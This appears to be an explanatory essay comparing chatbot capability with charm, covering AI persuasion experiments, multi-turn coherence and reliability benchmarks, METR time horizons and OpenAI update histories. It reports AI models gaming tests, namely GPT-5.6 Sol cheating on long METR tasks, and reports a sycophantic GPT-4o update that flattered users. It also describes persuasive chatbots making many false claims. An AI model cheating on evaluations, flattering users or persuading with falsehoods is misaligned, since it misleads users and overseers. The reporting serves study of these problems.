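The researchers then separated several influences on persuasion. They also had a model check the accuracy of 466,769 claims, after comparing a sample of its verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers. The table gives both results in percentage points:

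| Change | Added effect on opinions | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | 1.6 | Up, when post-training was the same |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 | −12.5 |
| A reward model choosing each reply (open models) | 2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on persuasive conversations (open models) | 0.3, within chance | +4.9 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | −16 for the newer GPT-4o |
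| Information about the user | 0.4 | – |

The update that Ruthenis thought had changed only GPT-4o's personality came out between the two versions of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues treat the versions as equal in size and different only in post-training, although OpenAI hasn't published the details. The newer version was much better at changing minds, but a larger share of its claims were wrong. Someone who talked politics with both could easily have thought the newer one knew more.

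Davidson and colleagues' formula converts this gain into an equivalent increase in compute. If ten times the compute adds 1.59 points, then 3.5 points are worth 10^(3.5/1.59), or about 160 times the compute. This figure is very uncertain and could be as low as 44 or as high as nearly 1,900 within the researchers' margin of error for the effect of compute. The estimate is large partly because extra compute improves persuasion so little, which also inflated the figures for preference votes.

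The reward model in the table chose among the chatbot's replies without changing its weights, unlike the reward models that developers use in post-training. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised a small Llama with 8 billion weights from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The small model could already write the more persuasive replies, but it needed the reward model to select them. The method added much less to commercial models, about 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their replies to the same message vary less.

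Charm explains little of the models' persuasiveness. Each model got one of eight prompts, including ones for storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, a method that relies on sympathetic listening. The most effective prompt was an instruction to supply facts and evidence. The prompts for moral appeals and deep canvassing were less effective than a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across the prompts, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

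Many of those extra claims were false. When the newer GPT-4o was prompted to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, because telling a large Llama model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive. But that instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points, so this was a weak test. It's more likely that accuracy fell because a model told to produce many facts runs out of true ones.

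### Against expert persuaders

By 2026, chatbots could argue more persuasively than people who argue for a living. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first released in June, tested models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 against several groups of human persuaders. The people they tried to persuade weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

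| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinions | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them had two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They then used more facts, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be due to chance.

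The AI lost its 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' speed and length. It normally replied within a second, with 294 words on average, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. Under these limits, the number of checkable claims the AI made in each conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

Matching coached champions at their own pace is still impressive, but most of the AI's advantage over them came from how much material it could produce. The researchers changed speed and length together, so nobody knows which matters more. The setup also slightly disadvantaged the humans, who couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply.

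Slowing the AI down also made people rate it 7.5 points higher on seeming human, even though it persuaded them less. Their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood fell by only 6 or 7. Passing as human and changing minds are therefore different skills, and improving one could make the other worse.

In a last experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a chat about something else, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and Claude an extra 21.3 pence. Donations are harder to dismiss as politeness towards the researchers than changes on a rating scale, though only £1 was at stake for each person.

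Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about politics, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. They found no remaining effect of either the AI or the humans on donations.

### Convincing people and being right

On the conversational-skill view, the persuasion results are evidence of a large gain in capability. The chatbots did something difficult better than trained people, and researchers measured it by its effect on listeners rather than by how much listeners liked it. A sceptic who says newer chatbots are merely more pleasant has to explain why people gave three times as much extra money after talking to one.

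The results are much weaker evidence about reasoning, because the researchers assigned each chatbot its position. In the 2025 experiments, these positions came from both the left and the right of British politics. A model could score well by finding plausible support for whatever it had to defend, without working out which side had the better case. That takes skill, as it does for human debaters, but it is a different task from judging a medical study or finding the flaw in a proof, where the hard part is reaching the right conclusion.

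Turing tests have a similar gap. In the 2024 experiment, interrogators who asked about logic or maths were right 78% of the time. Hard questions may have exposed the models, but Jones and Bergen warn that this is only a correlation. People who thought to ask such questions may have been better at the game anyway. In the three-party version, undergraduates asked more of these questions than Prolific workers and caught the machines more often, but they also did better with almost every other approach. Interrogators also learn little from a wrong answer, since many people would get the question wrong too.

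Listeners in the persuasion experiments could not be relied on to notice false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether the listener suspected it of making things up. The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. A person who feels better informed after talking to a new chatbot may therefore simply have heard more claims, true or false.

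## Benchmarks of coherence and reliability

Researchers can test a chatbot's coherence and reliability without asking users how the conversation felt. For example, they can check whether a dessert recipe contains almonds, or count how many times out of ten a program runs. This makes the case for counting coherence and reliability as capabilities stronger than the case for counting tone. They also matter more as jobs get longer, because a slightly lower error rate can determine whether a long job gets finished, while a slightly warmer manner just makes each reply a little nicer.

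This argument could be wrong in two ways. A chatbot may lose track of a conversation only because its users explain things badly, in which case a better prompt would help as much as a better model. Or coherence and reliability may rise along with general ability, so measuring them separately would add nothing.

### Getting lost in a conversation

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested what happens when a user explains a task bit by bit, as people often do. They took 600 complete instructions from existing tests and split each into short pieces, or shards. One was a school maths problem that asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he builds 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages give the building rate, the target and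 the melting rate.

The instructions covered six tasks: writing Python functions, querying databases, sending commands to other software, solving maths problems, captioning tables, and summarising about twenty documents. Each model received every instruction in three ways: complete, as a bulleted list of all the shards, and one shard at a time. In the last version, a small language model simulated the user and chose which shard to reveal next. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the shards ran out, so a model that guessed wrongly early on could try again. Laban and Hayashi tested 15 models and ran every combination ten times, producing more than 200,000 conversations.

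With the bulleted list, models scored 95% as high as they did with the complete instruction. With one shard at a time, they scored 61% as high. The list contained the same information as the shards, so the loss came from spreading it over several messages. Scores fell about as much for strong models as for weak ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, wrote correct database queries 97% of the time from complete instructions and 44% of the time from shards.

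The ten runs let the researchers separate a model's best results from the spread between its runs. If S₁ to S_N are a model's scores on one instruction, each from 0 to 100, then:

average performance = (S₁ + … + S_N) / N

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Splitting complete instructions into shards lowered aptitude by 16% on average but raised unreliability by 112%. With shards, a model's good and bad runs on the same instruction differed by about 50 points.

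These formulas can mislead when an answer is simply right or wrong, as in four of the six tasks. Suppose a model solves a problem in all ten runs when it gets the complete instruction, but in only two when the instruction comes in shards. Two successes in ten still put the 90th percentile at 100, so the model's aptitude on that problem hasn't changed and the whole loss counts as unreliability. Someone who has time for only one conversation would say the model had mostly lost the ability. When Laban and Hayashi report a small loss of aptitude, they mean that the models could still succeed now and then.

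### Whether a careful user can prevent it

One possible fix is to lower the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. For GPT-4o with complete instructions, setting it to zero cut unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8. With instructions split into shards, unreliability only fell from 41 points to 32, and for the smaller GPT-4o-mini it didn't fall at all.

Laban and Hayashi had more success with repeating what the user had already said. These are average scores on the four tasks with right or wrong answers:

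| How the model received the task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction | 87 | 93 |
| List of all the shards | 84 | 91 |
| One shard per message | 50 | 59 |
| One shard per message, with all earlier shards repeated each time | 62 | 65 |
| One shard per message, then a final message with all of them | 67 | 77 |

In the last row, the final message contains the same information as the list in the second row, but it comes after a longer conversation, and GPT-4o scores 14 points lower. Laban and Hayashi found that models tend to answer too early, fill the gaps with guesses and keep building on those guesses even after the user has supplied the facts.

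A user who knows this can start a new conversation and paste in the whole request, and an old model should then get nearly the full score. A new model that stays on track has therefore gained the ability to put a request together from several messages, which the careful user did for the old model, rather than the ability to solve Jay's problem. This is a real gain for anyone who doesn't know all the requirements at the start, including the many people who use a chatbot to work out what they want.

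The experiment doesn't show how much a better prompt could help. The researchers deliberately didn't tell the models that information would arrive gradually, because a real user wouldn't normally say so. An instruction to ask questions before answering might have prevented some of the early guesses.

The simulated user is another weakness. It never changed its mind or wandered off the subject, so Laban and Hayashi think real conversations would go worse. But a real user might also notice a wrong assumption and correct it, which the simulated user wasn't told to do. Revealing one small fact per message may also seem unnaturally vague, though in a smaller experiment with two models, splitting an instruction into two pieces was enough to cause the problem.

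### Newer models

The team has since repeated the experiment on models from GPT-5 onward. The loss shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on the Python tasks. The overall improvement may be smaller, because The Decoder describes the new figure as comparing shards with the list, whereas the 39% compares shards with complete instructions. Measured against the list, the original 2025 models lost about 36%.

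Another benchmark, *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), has recorded much more progress. It tests four skills that long conversations require: following an instruction from the first message, connecting details the user mentioned along the way, revising a document over several rounds, and staying consistent with earlier replies. For each conversation, a person wrote a yes-or-no question about the final reply, such as whether any of the suggested desserts contain nuts, and a language model answers it. A warm tone doesn't help a chatbot pass this kind of check. The verdicts agreed with experienced human raters 93% of the time, according to the *MultiChallenge* leaderboard page of Scale AI, the company that made the test. Agreement was 36% when the judge model got the whole conversation but no such question.

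In January 2025, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed 41.4% of the conversations. By March 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 65.7%, with two OpenAI models close behind, and Gupta, Siegel and Ayestaran (2026), in *MultiChallenge Update*, wondered whether 66% might be a soft ceiling for current methods. Scores on the Scale Labs leaderboard have since passed that level, with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol now at 82%, Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 79% and Meta's Muse Spark at 76%, each with a margin of error of four or five points.

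The rise from 41% to 82% overstates the progress. The test includes only conversations that at least three of six models from 2024 had failed. A different model of equal ability would have failed some other conversations and scored higher on the selected ones. Scale AI also changed the judge and revised 54 tasks during that period. The rise from 66% to 82% is better evidence of progress, because none of the leading models was among the six used to select the conversations.

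Progress also differed between skills. In March 2026, Gemini 3 Pro passed 82% of the conversations that required connecting earlier details. Models were worst at revising a document, the skill people rely on when they redraft a report with a chatbot. No model passed more than 57.5% of the revision conversations, and the average was about 38.5%.

Extra reasoning before answering doesn't reliably help. The version of GPT-5.1 that reasons at length scored 63%, and the instant version scored 51%. But Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56% without such reasoning and 37% with the maximum amount, and Scale AI doesn't explain the drop. The two reasoning models in Laban and Hayashi's experiment lost about as much performance as the others, and their replies were a third longer, which left more room for wrong assumptions.

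Coherence partly overlaps with personality in this test. The consistency questions penalise a chatbot that gives in to a user who is wrong, so a model trained to be agreeable could lose points. Asking good questions is also partly a habit, and a generally strong model can still be too ready to guess. Scale Labs has a separate benchmark, HiL-Bench, that tests whether agents notice missing information and ask about it. Meta's Muse Wonder leads it with 80%, well ahead of OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra at 65%.

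### A hundred steps in a row

If each step of a job succeeds with probability p, errors are independent, and one error ruins the job, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ:

| Success per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

Someone who tries two chatbots for an afternoon would hardly notice that one is right 99% of the time and the other 99.9%, since even the worse one makes only one mistake in a hundred answers. But on a job that requires a hundred correct steps, the worse one fails nearly two times in three and the better one about one time in ten. The strongest reason to count reliability as a capability is that an improvement too small to notice in conversation can turn a job that a system usually fails into one it usually completes.

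By the same formula, a system has a 50% chance of completing a job of about 0.69 / (1 − p) steps. That is 69 steps when p is 99% and 693 when p is 99.9%, so cutting the error rate to a tenth lets a system complete jobs ten times as long with the same chance of success.

Real jobs often break the formula's assumptions, one of which is that nobody corrects errors. Suppose a system succeeds at 99% of steps but catches and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, perhaps by running the program it has just written. Only one step in a thousand then goes wrong for good, and the system completes a hundred steps 90% of the time. Checking its work helps it as much as making a tenth as many mistakes would. The models in Laban and Hayashi's experiment often built on their mistakes instead of correcting them.

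The other assumption is that errors are independent. Suppose all of a system's errors come from one kind of step, such as converting dates between formats, which makes up 1% of its work and always goes wrong. A hundred-step job then always succeeds if it has no dates to convert and always fails if it has any, so the 37% success rate is wrong in both cases.

Correlated errors also make repetition less useful. If three copies of a model are each right 90% of the time and make mistakes independently, the majority is right 97% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 90% of the time. A company can therefore improve reliability somewhat by running a model several times, but this only reduces errors that vary from run to run.

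### Time horizons at 50% and 80% success

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, has evidence on how errors are distributed in longer tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled people to complete software tasks and records how long they take. It runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. The agent usually finishes much faster than the person.

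Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values from METR's data file as of 6 October 2026. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals, and the last column divides the first figure by the second:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) | 10.3 |
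| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) | 5.6 |

Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds four times out of five on tasks of about 70 minutes, which still leaves users to deal with one failure in five. Someone who heard only that it had a 12-hour horizon might expect it to finish a day's work reliably.

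The choice of success rate also changes how large an improvement looks. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.4 and the 80% horizon by a factor of only 1.4. From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2.7. The confidence intervals are too wide to conclude much from any single pair of models. Across many models, METR finds very similar trends at both success rates, so the gap between the two horizons doesn't seem to be closing.

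If tasks were chains of independent steps with a constant error rate, every ratio in the table would be about 3.1 (log 0.5 / log 0.8). The actual ratios run from 4 to 10, so success falls more gradually with task length than this model predicts, probably because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR's curve fitting may also contribute. It fits one smooth curve to tasks of all lengths, so a few odd failures on short tasks can lower the 80% horizon.

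METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR now runs each task six times. If the tasks had all been equally hard, with a 50% chance of success on each run, the agent would have succeeded all six times on fewer than 2% of them. Most of GPT-5's failures at this length were therefore predictable in principle, and someone who learned which tasks it could do would get far better results than the 50% average.

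METR warns that measurements above 16 hours, including the 50% figure for Mythos Preview, are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert. The model's 80% figure of 3.1 hours is well within the range METR can measure, so it is safer to quote. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already called the tasks nearly saturated.

Cheating has made the longest horizons even harder to interpret. Metavert reports that METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much that its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR did not stand by either estimate.

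Many jobs require a success rate far above 80%, but METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Even for a single task, an evaluator would need about 300 runs without a failure to be fairly sure that the success rate was above 99%.

METR also notes that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. Scores on Scale Labs' site suggest that this difference can matter a lot. The best agents pass more than 99% of the tasks on one software engineering test, while the best score on the Remote Labor Index, a test made of paid remote work, is 21%. The tests differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to reliability, but a near-perfect score on clean tasks clearly doesn't guarantee a high score on paid work.

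### Whether reliability has kept up with accuracy

The 80% horizon doesn't show whether an agent would succeed again at the same task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this consistency directly in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Two of them, Kapoor and Narayanan, had earlier written about the gap between capability and reliability in AI products.

The researchers borrowed four ideas from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A reliable agent should behave the same way each time (consistency), cope with small changes (robustness), know when it is likely to be wrong (predictability), and avoid serious harm when it fails (safety). They split these into twelve measures and tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. One set of tasks was GAIA, 165 research questions that require web browsing and work with files. The other was τ-bench, in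 which an agent handles requests from airline customers. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose a lot but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed on repeat attempts, even with the temperature set to zero wherever the model allowed it.

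How bad this is depends on the formula. To measure consistency of outcomes, the researchers ran each task five times, found the share p of successful runs, and averaged this over all tasks:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

When a model attempts a task five times, five successes score 1 for consistency, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because Rabanser and colleagues designed the measure to be independent of accuracy. A model can therefore become much more useful while its consistency stays flat or falls. If an old model always failed at a set of tasks and a new one succeeded at each of them four times out of five, consistency would fall from 1 to 0.36, although any user would prefer the new model.

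The formula may also explain why two findings seem to conflict. Rabanser and colleagues found that small models were often as consistent as large ones or more so, while Laban and Hayashi found that more able models were steadier when given complete instructions. Laban and Hayashi's measure of unreliability is also lowest for tasks that a model always solves or always fails. A better model therefore looks steadier on easy tasks, where it comes closer to always succeeding, and less steady on hard tasks, where it sometimes succeeds but a weaker model always fails.

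The overall score falls if an agent takes a different route to the same answer or uses a different amount of computing power, though a chatbot's user might not mind either difference. An auditor would care about the route, but someone who only wants a flight changed probably wouldn't.

Other results don't depend on this formula. To measure robustness to wording, the researchers divided a model's accuracy on reworded requests by its accuracy on the originals. Models varied widely. Some did noticeably worse when only the phrasing changed, though most coped well with technical faults such as a tool returning an error. The newest models were generally a little better. Ordinary users don't know which wording works best, so robustness to wording is a clear gain for them.

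The agents also rated their own confidence after each task. In recent models, especially Claude, average confidence came closer to the actual success rate. But on GAIA, the ratings did not get noticeably better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and in some of the newest models they got worse. A model that gives every answer a 70% confidence rating and is right 70% of the time is well calibrated, but its ratings don't help a user decide which answers to check.

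In the airline tasks, the newest models broke rules, such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity, much less often. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of the overall score because an average would hide a rare disaster. The small improvement in that score therefore doesn't reflect the drop in violations, which was one of the clearest gains.

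This evidence comes from only two benchmarks, with one way of running the agents on each. It still counts against the idea that reliability simply follows from general ability, because the same models improved a lot in calibration and rule-following but hardly at all in consistency. A forecaster who knows only that a new model is more accurate can't assume it will also be more consistent.

### A benchmark for likability

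Memory and a pleasant manner can also come apart. Rahman, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LikeBench*, tried to score how well a chatbot adapts to a particular person. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 50 detailed personalities, covering traits such as imagination and trust as well as how directly each person talks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then played these people in ten sessions of five exchanges each. After every exchange, it graded the chatbot's reply from 1 to 5 on seven points:

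- matching the user's emotions
- matching the user's formality
- explaining at the right level
- understanding references
- getting the length right
- suiting the user's sense of humour
- bringing up personal details naturally

GPT-5 came first with an average of 3.94, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 with 3.83, DeepSeek R1 with 3.67, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 3.39 and Alibaba's Qwen3 with 2.87. The researchers also asked each model to list the facts it had learned about the user. Qwen3 listed 43 per person and was right 93% of the time, while DeepSeek R1 listed 17 and was right 86% of the time. Yet R1's likability score was 28% higher, so a person choosing between the two by feel would probably pick R1 despite its weaker memory.

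Some of the seven points concern skill more than charm. GPT-5 did best on one of these, explaining at the right level, with 4.40. It did worse on length (3.49, against 3.95 for Claude Sonnet 4) because many of its replies were longer than the user wanted. Arena's voters, who compare two answers to a single request, tend to favor long answers, but a user who has asked for brevity over ten sessions may not.

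If models were learning about their users, their scores should have risen from session to session. Most rose over the first three sessions. All five then fell until the sixth, when the conversations became more complicated, and only GPT-5's recovered clearly. Over all ten sessions, GPT-5's score was flat and the others' declined slightly. When the researchers had each model keep a short summary of the user's preferences and update it after every exchange, GPT-5's score rose to 4.06 and Claude Sonnet 4's to 3.91, but the other models' scores didn't improve.

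All these scores depend on one language model's simulation of what 50 invented people would like. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the personalities, played them and did the grading, so an error about what shy or blunt people enjoy would affect every stage. Rahman and colleagues found no sign that it favoured itself, since it ranked fourth, but another judge might have ranked it lower. They checked the grades by reviewing conversations from five of the 50 profiles and reported strong agreement, but gave no figure.

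The invented people's preferences also never change. GPT-5 tended to become more relaxed and start joking as a session went on, and it lost points whenever the profile described someone who disliked humour. A real person might have come to like the jokes, or found them even more annoying than Claude 3.7 Sonnet predicted.

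## What chatbot releases show

Chatbot updates often change the chatbot's manner, abilities and software all at once, which makes them poor experiments. But they involve far more people than any study, and companies sometimes explain afterwards what they changed and what their own tests had found. OpenAI gave one of its fullest explanations after an update to GPT-4o went wrong in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

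OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, the company could see that the new version was far too sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about a day.

OpenAI published two accounts of GPT‑4o's sycophancy. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had adjusted the model's default personality and relied too much on short-term user feedback. Willison called this account "relatively thin". He much preferred the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which he compared to a good engineering report on an outage.

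In the second account, OpenAI explains how it combines several reward signals in training. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, and others reflect whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

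An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs-up counts for 10% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 0.76 to 0.63. At 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.64. The order changes at about 29%, so a fairly small adjustment near that weight could change which reply the training rewards. OpenAI hasn't published its real weights.

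Before the launch, OpenAI tested the model on prepared sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their ratings and behaviour with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. But some expert testers, who had spent time talking to the model in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", said its behaviour felt slightly off. They worried more about its tone and style and didn't identify the problem as sycophancy. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because of the users' positive response, and later called this "the wrong call".

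The vibe check was a better warning here than the user test, although Ruthenis had dismissed it as easy to game. The testers may have done better because they knew how OpenAI wanted the model to behave and were looking for departures from it, whereas a user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down is judging one reply. But this is only one case, and OpenAI didn't say how often its testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out fine. If they object to most changes of tone, their objection to this one is weak evidence that they can spot a bad update.

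It's also unclear whether the flattering model was more capable. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for 25 April say the update made the model better at solving science and mathematics problems and at choosing what to remember. The rollback removed any such gains along with the flattery. OpenAI gave no scores for these gains, so outsiders can't tell whether users in the A/B test were responding to better answers, more agreeable ones or both.

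OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with users who get tired of flattery, but not with those who never find out that the advice they enjoyed was bad.

### Earlier updates to GPT-4o

By April 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and described them as focused on "personality and helpfulness". Ruthenis guessed that one GPT-4o update had improved only the model's personality. The last update listed in OpenAI's notes before he posted his essay is dated 29 January 2025, five weeks earlier.

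If that was the update he meant, OpenAI's description of it weakens the claim that only the personality had changed. The company said it had moved the cutoff of the model's training data from November 2023 to June 2024, and it claimed higher scores on tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge and image understanding. The same description says that GPT-4o had become more enthusiastic about emoji. A user who thought the model felt smarter could have been responding to newer knowledge, better mathematics or a livelier manner. The description gives no scores, so it doesn't show how large the gains were.

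OpenAI was more cautious about an update in August 2024. It said that users tended to prefer the new version but that it couldn't specify exactly how the responses differed, because measuring such changes was still a research problem.

### GPT-5 and the people who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT. The model's system card, which describes the model and its safety tests, presents the quick version of GPT-5 as the successor to GPT-4o. OpenAI reported that the GPT-5 system outperformed earlier models on benchmarks, and claimed it had made progress in reducing false statements and sycophancy and in following instructions. But users complained that the replies felt cold and clinical, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 after “code red” Google threat alert*, and some asked for GPT-4o back. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

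The reaction of people who missed GPT-4o counts against the assumption that a more capable model will feel better to use. It is less useful for testing whether people mistake charm for intelligence, because someone can find a chatbot cold and still think it clever. A researcher testing that would have had to ask these users which model they trusted with a hard question.

Several other factors could have contributed to the complaints. GPT-5 came with a router, software that sends each request to either a quick model or one that reasons at length, so someone who had always chosen GPT-4o could now get replies from more than one model. Regular users had also learned how to prompt GPT-4o, and those habits may have worked less well with GPT-5. Less flattery could have made GPT-5 seem colder, even if it was a real improvement. The complaints also don't show how common the feeling was, because people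 who were content with GPT-5 had little reason to post.

In November 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 and xAI released Grok 4.1. Both companies presented their models largely as better to talk to. This shows what the companies expect customers to care about, but it is weak evidence about what changed in training. A model advertised for its warmth may also have become more accurate. If people preferred it to its predecessor in a blind comparison, that wouldn't show whether they chose it for its warmth or its accuracy.

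### Updates that kept the same model

A few releases changed much less, which makes them easier to interpret. On 22 January 2026, OpenAI altered the personality of GPT-5.2 Instant, the version that answers without a long period of reasoning, to make it more conversational and better at adapting its tone. OpenAI labelled this a system prompt update, so the weights presumably stayed the same. Anyone who thought the update had made the model smarter was responding to its manner, or to instructions that made better use of abilities it already had.

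OpenAI could have tested this change by giving each version of the prompt to a random group of users, then comparing how much each group liked the replies and how many of the replies were correct. If it did, it hasn't published the results. There is some reason to check accuracy, because in the experiments on warmth, prompting a model to be warm sometimes made it less accurate.

OpenAI's o3-pro, released in June 2025, also kept the underlying model, o3, but had it think for longer before answering. OpenAI said that expert reviewers preferred o3-pro to o3 in every category they tested, including science, programming and writing. OpenAI also used a stricter test of reliability, in which a model gets credit for a question only if it answers correctly in all four attempts. A model whose attempts each succeed independently 80% of the time would pass on about 41% of questions, compared with about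 81% for a model whose attempts succeed 95% of the time.

Whether o3-pro was more capable than o3 depends on whether extra thinking time counts as a setting or as part of the model. In practice, o3-pro gave more dependable answers than o3 did by default.

The same setting can also reduce what a product does. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking at its Standard and Light levels because it had found that users preferred faster responses. By mistake, it also shortened the Extended level, which it didn't restore until 4 February. For more than three weeks, people who had chosen Extended for their hardest questions got less reasoning than OpenAI intended, from a model with the same name. Some of them may have felt, perhaps correctly, that the chatbot had become less intelligent. Meanwhile, people using Standard may have been happier with the product even though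 it had less time to work out its answers.

### Tone and accuracy in the same update

Most updates in 2026 changed both the style and the substance of answers. OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant again on 10 February, promising a more measured tone and clearer answers that put the most important information first. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman described it as "not a huge change". Putting the main point first is partly a matter of layout, but a chatbot also has to work out which point matters most, which is easy to get wrong when someone asks for advice.

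On 3 March, OpenAI promised that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant would bring more accurate answers, better use of web results, and fewer needless caveats and dead ends. It said that the update focused on tone, relevance and conversational flow, which "don't always show up in benchmarks". On 16 March, it announced a second update that improved the tone of follow-up remarks and removed teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…". It did not claim that the second update made answers more accurate.

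The 4 March update might have given users more correct answers, but the 17 March update probably didn't, if OpenAI's description was complete. Users who noticed an improvement could have described it in the same words after either update. OpenAI's notes give no accuracy figures for either one, so they aren't enough to confirm that the first did more than the second.

OpenAI updated the style of GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May 2026. It said the model was now easier to read and more natural in everyday conversation, with fewer replies that were too long or full of bullet points. Shorter replies may have lost the model votes on Arena, where length had helped. OpenAI removed canvas, a separate editing window, from GPT-5.5 at the same time, so canvas users' opinions of the update could reflect either change.

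By August, the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" could refer to different models in different OpenAI products. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) explains that the models replacing GPT-5.5 Instant in ordinary chats were new versions of GPT-5.6, while ChatGPT Work, which carries out longer office tasks, and the coding tool Codex kept the July versions.

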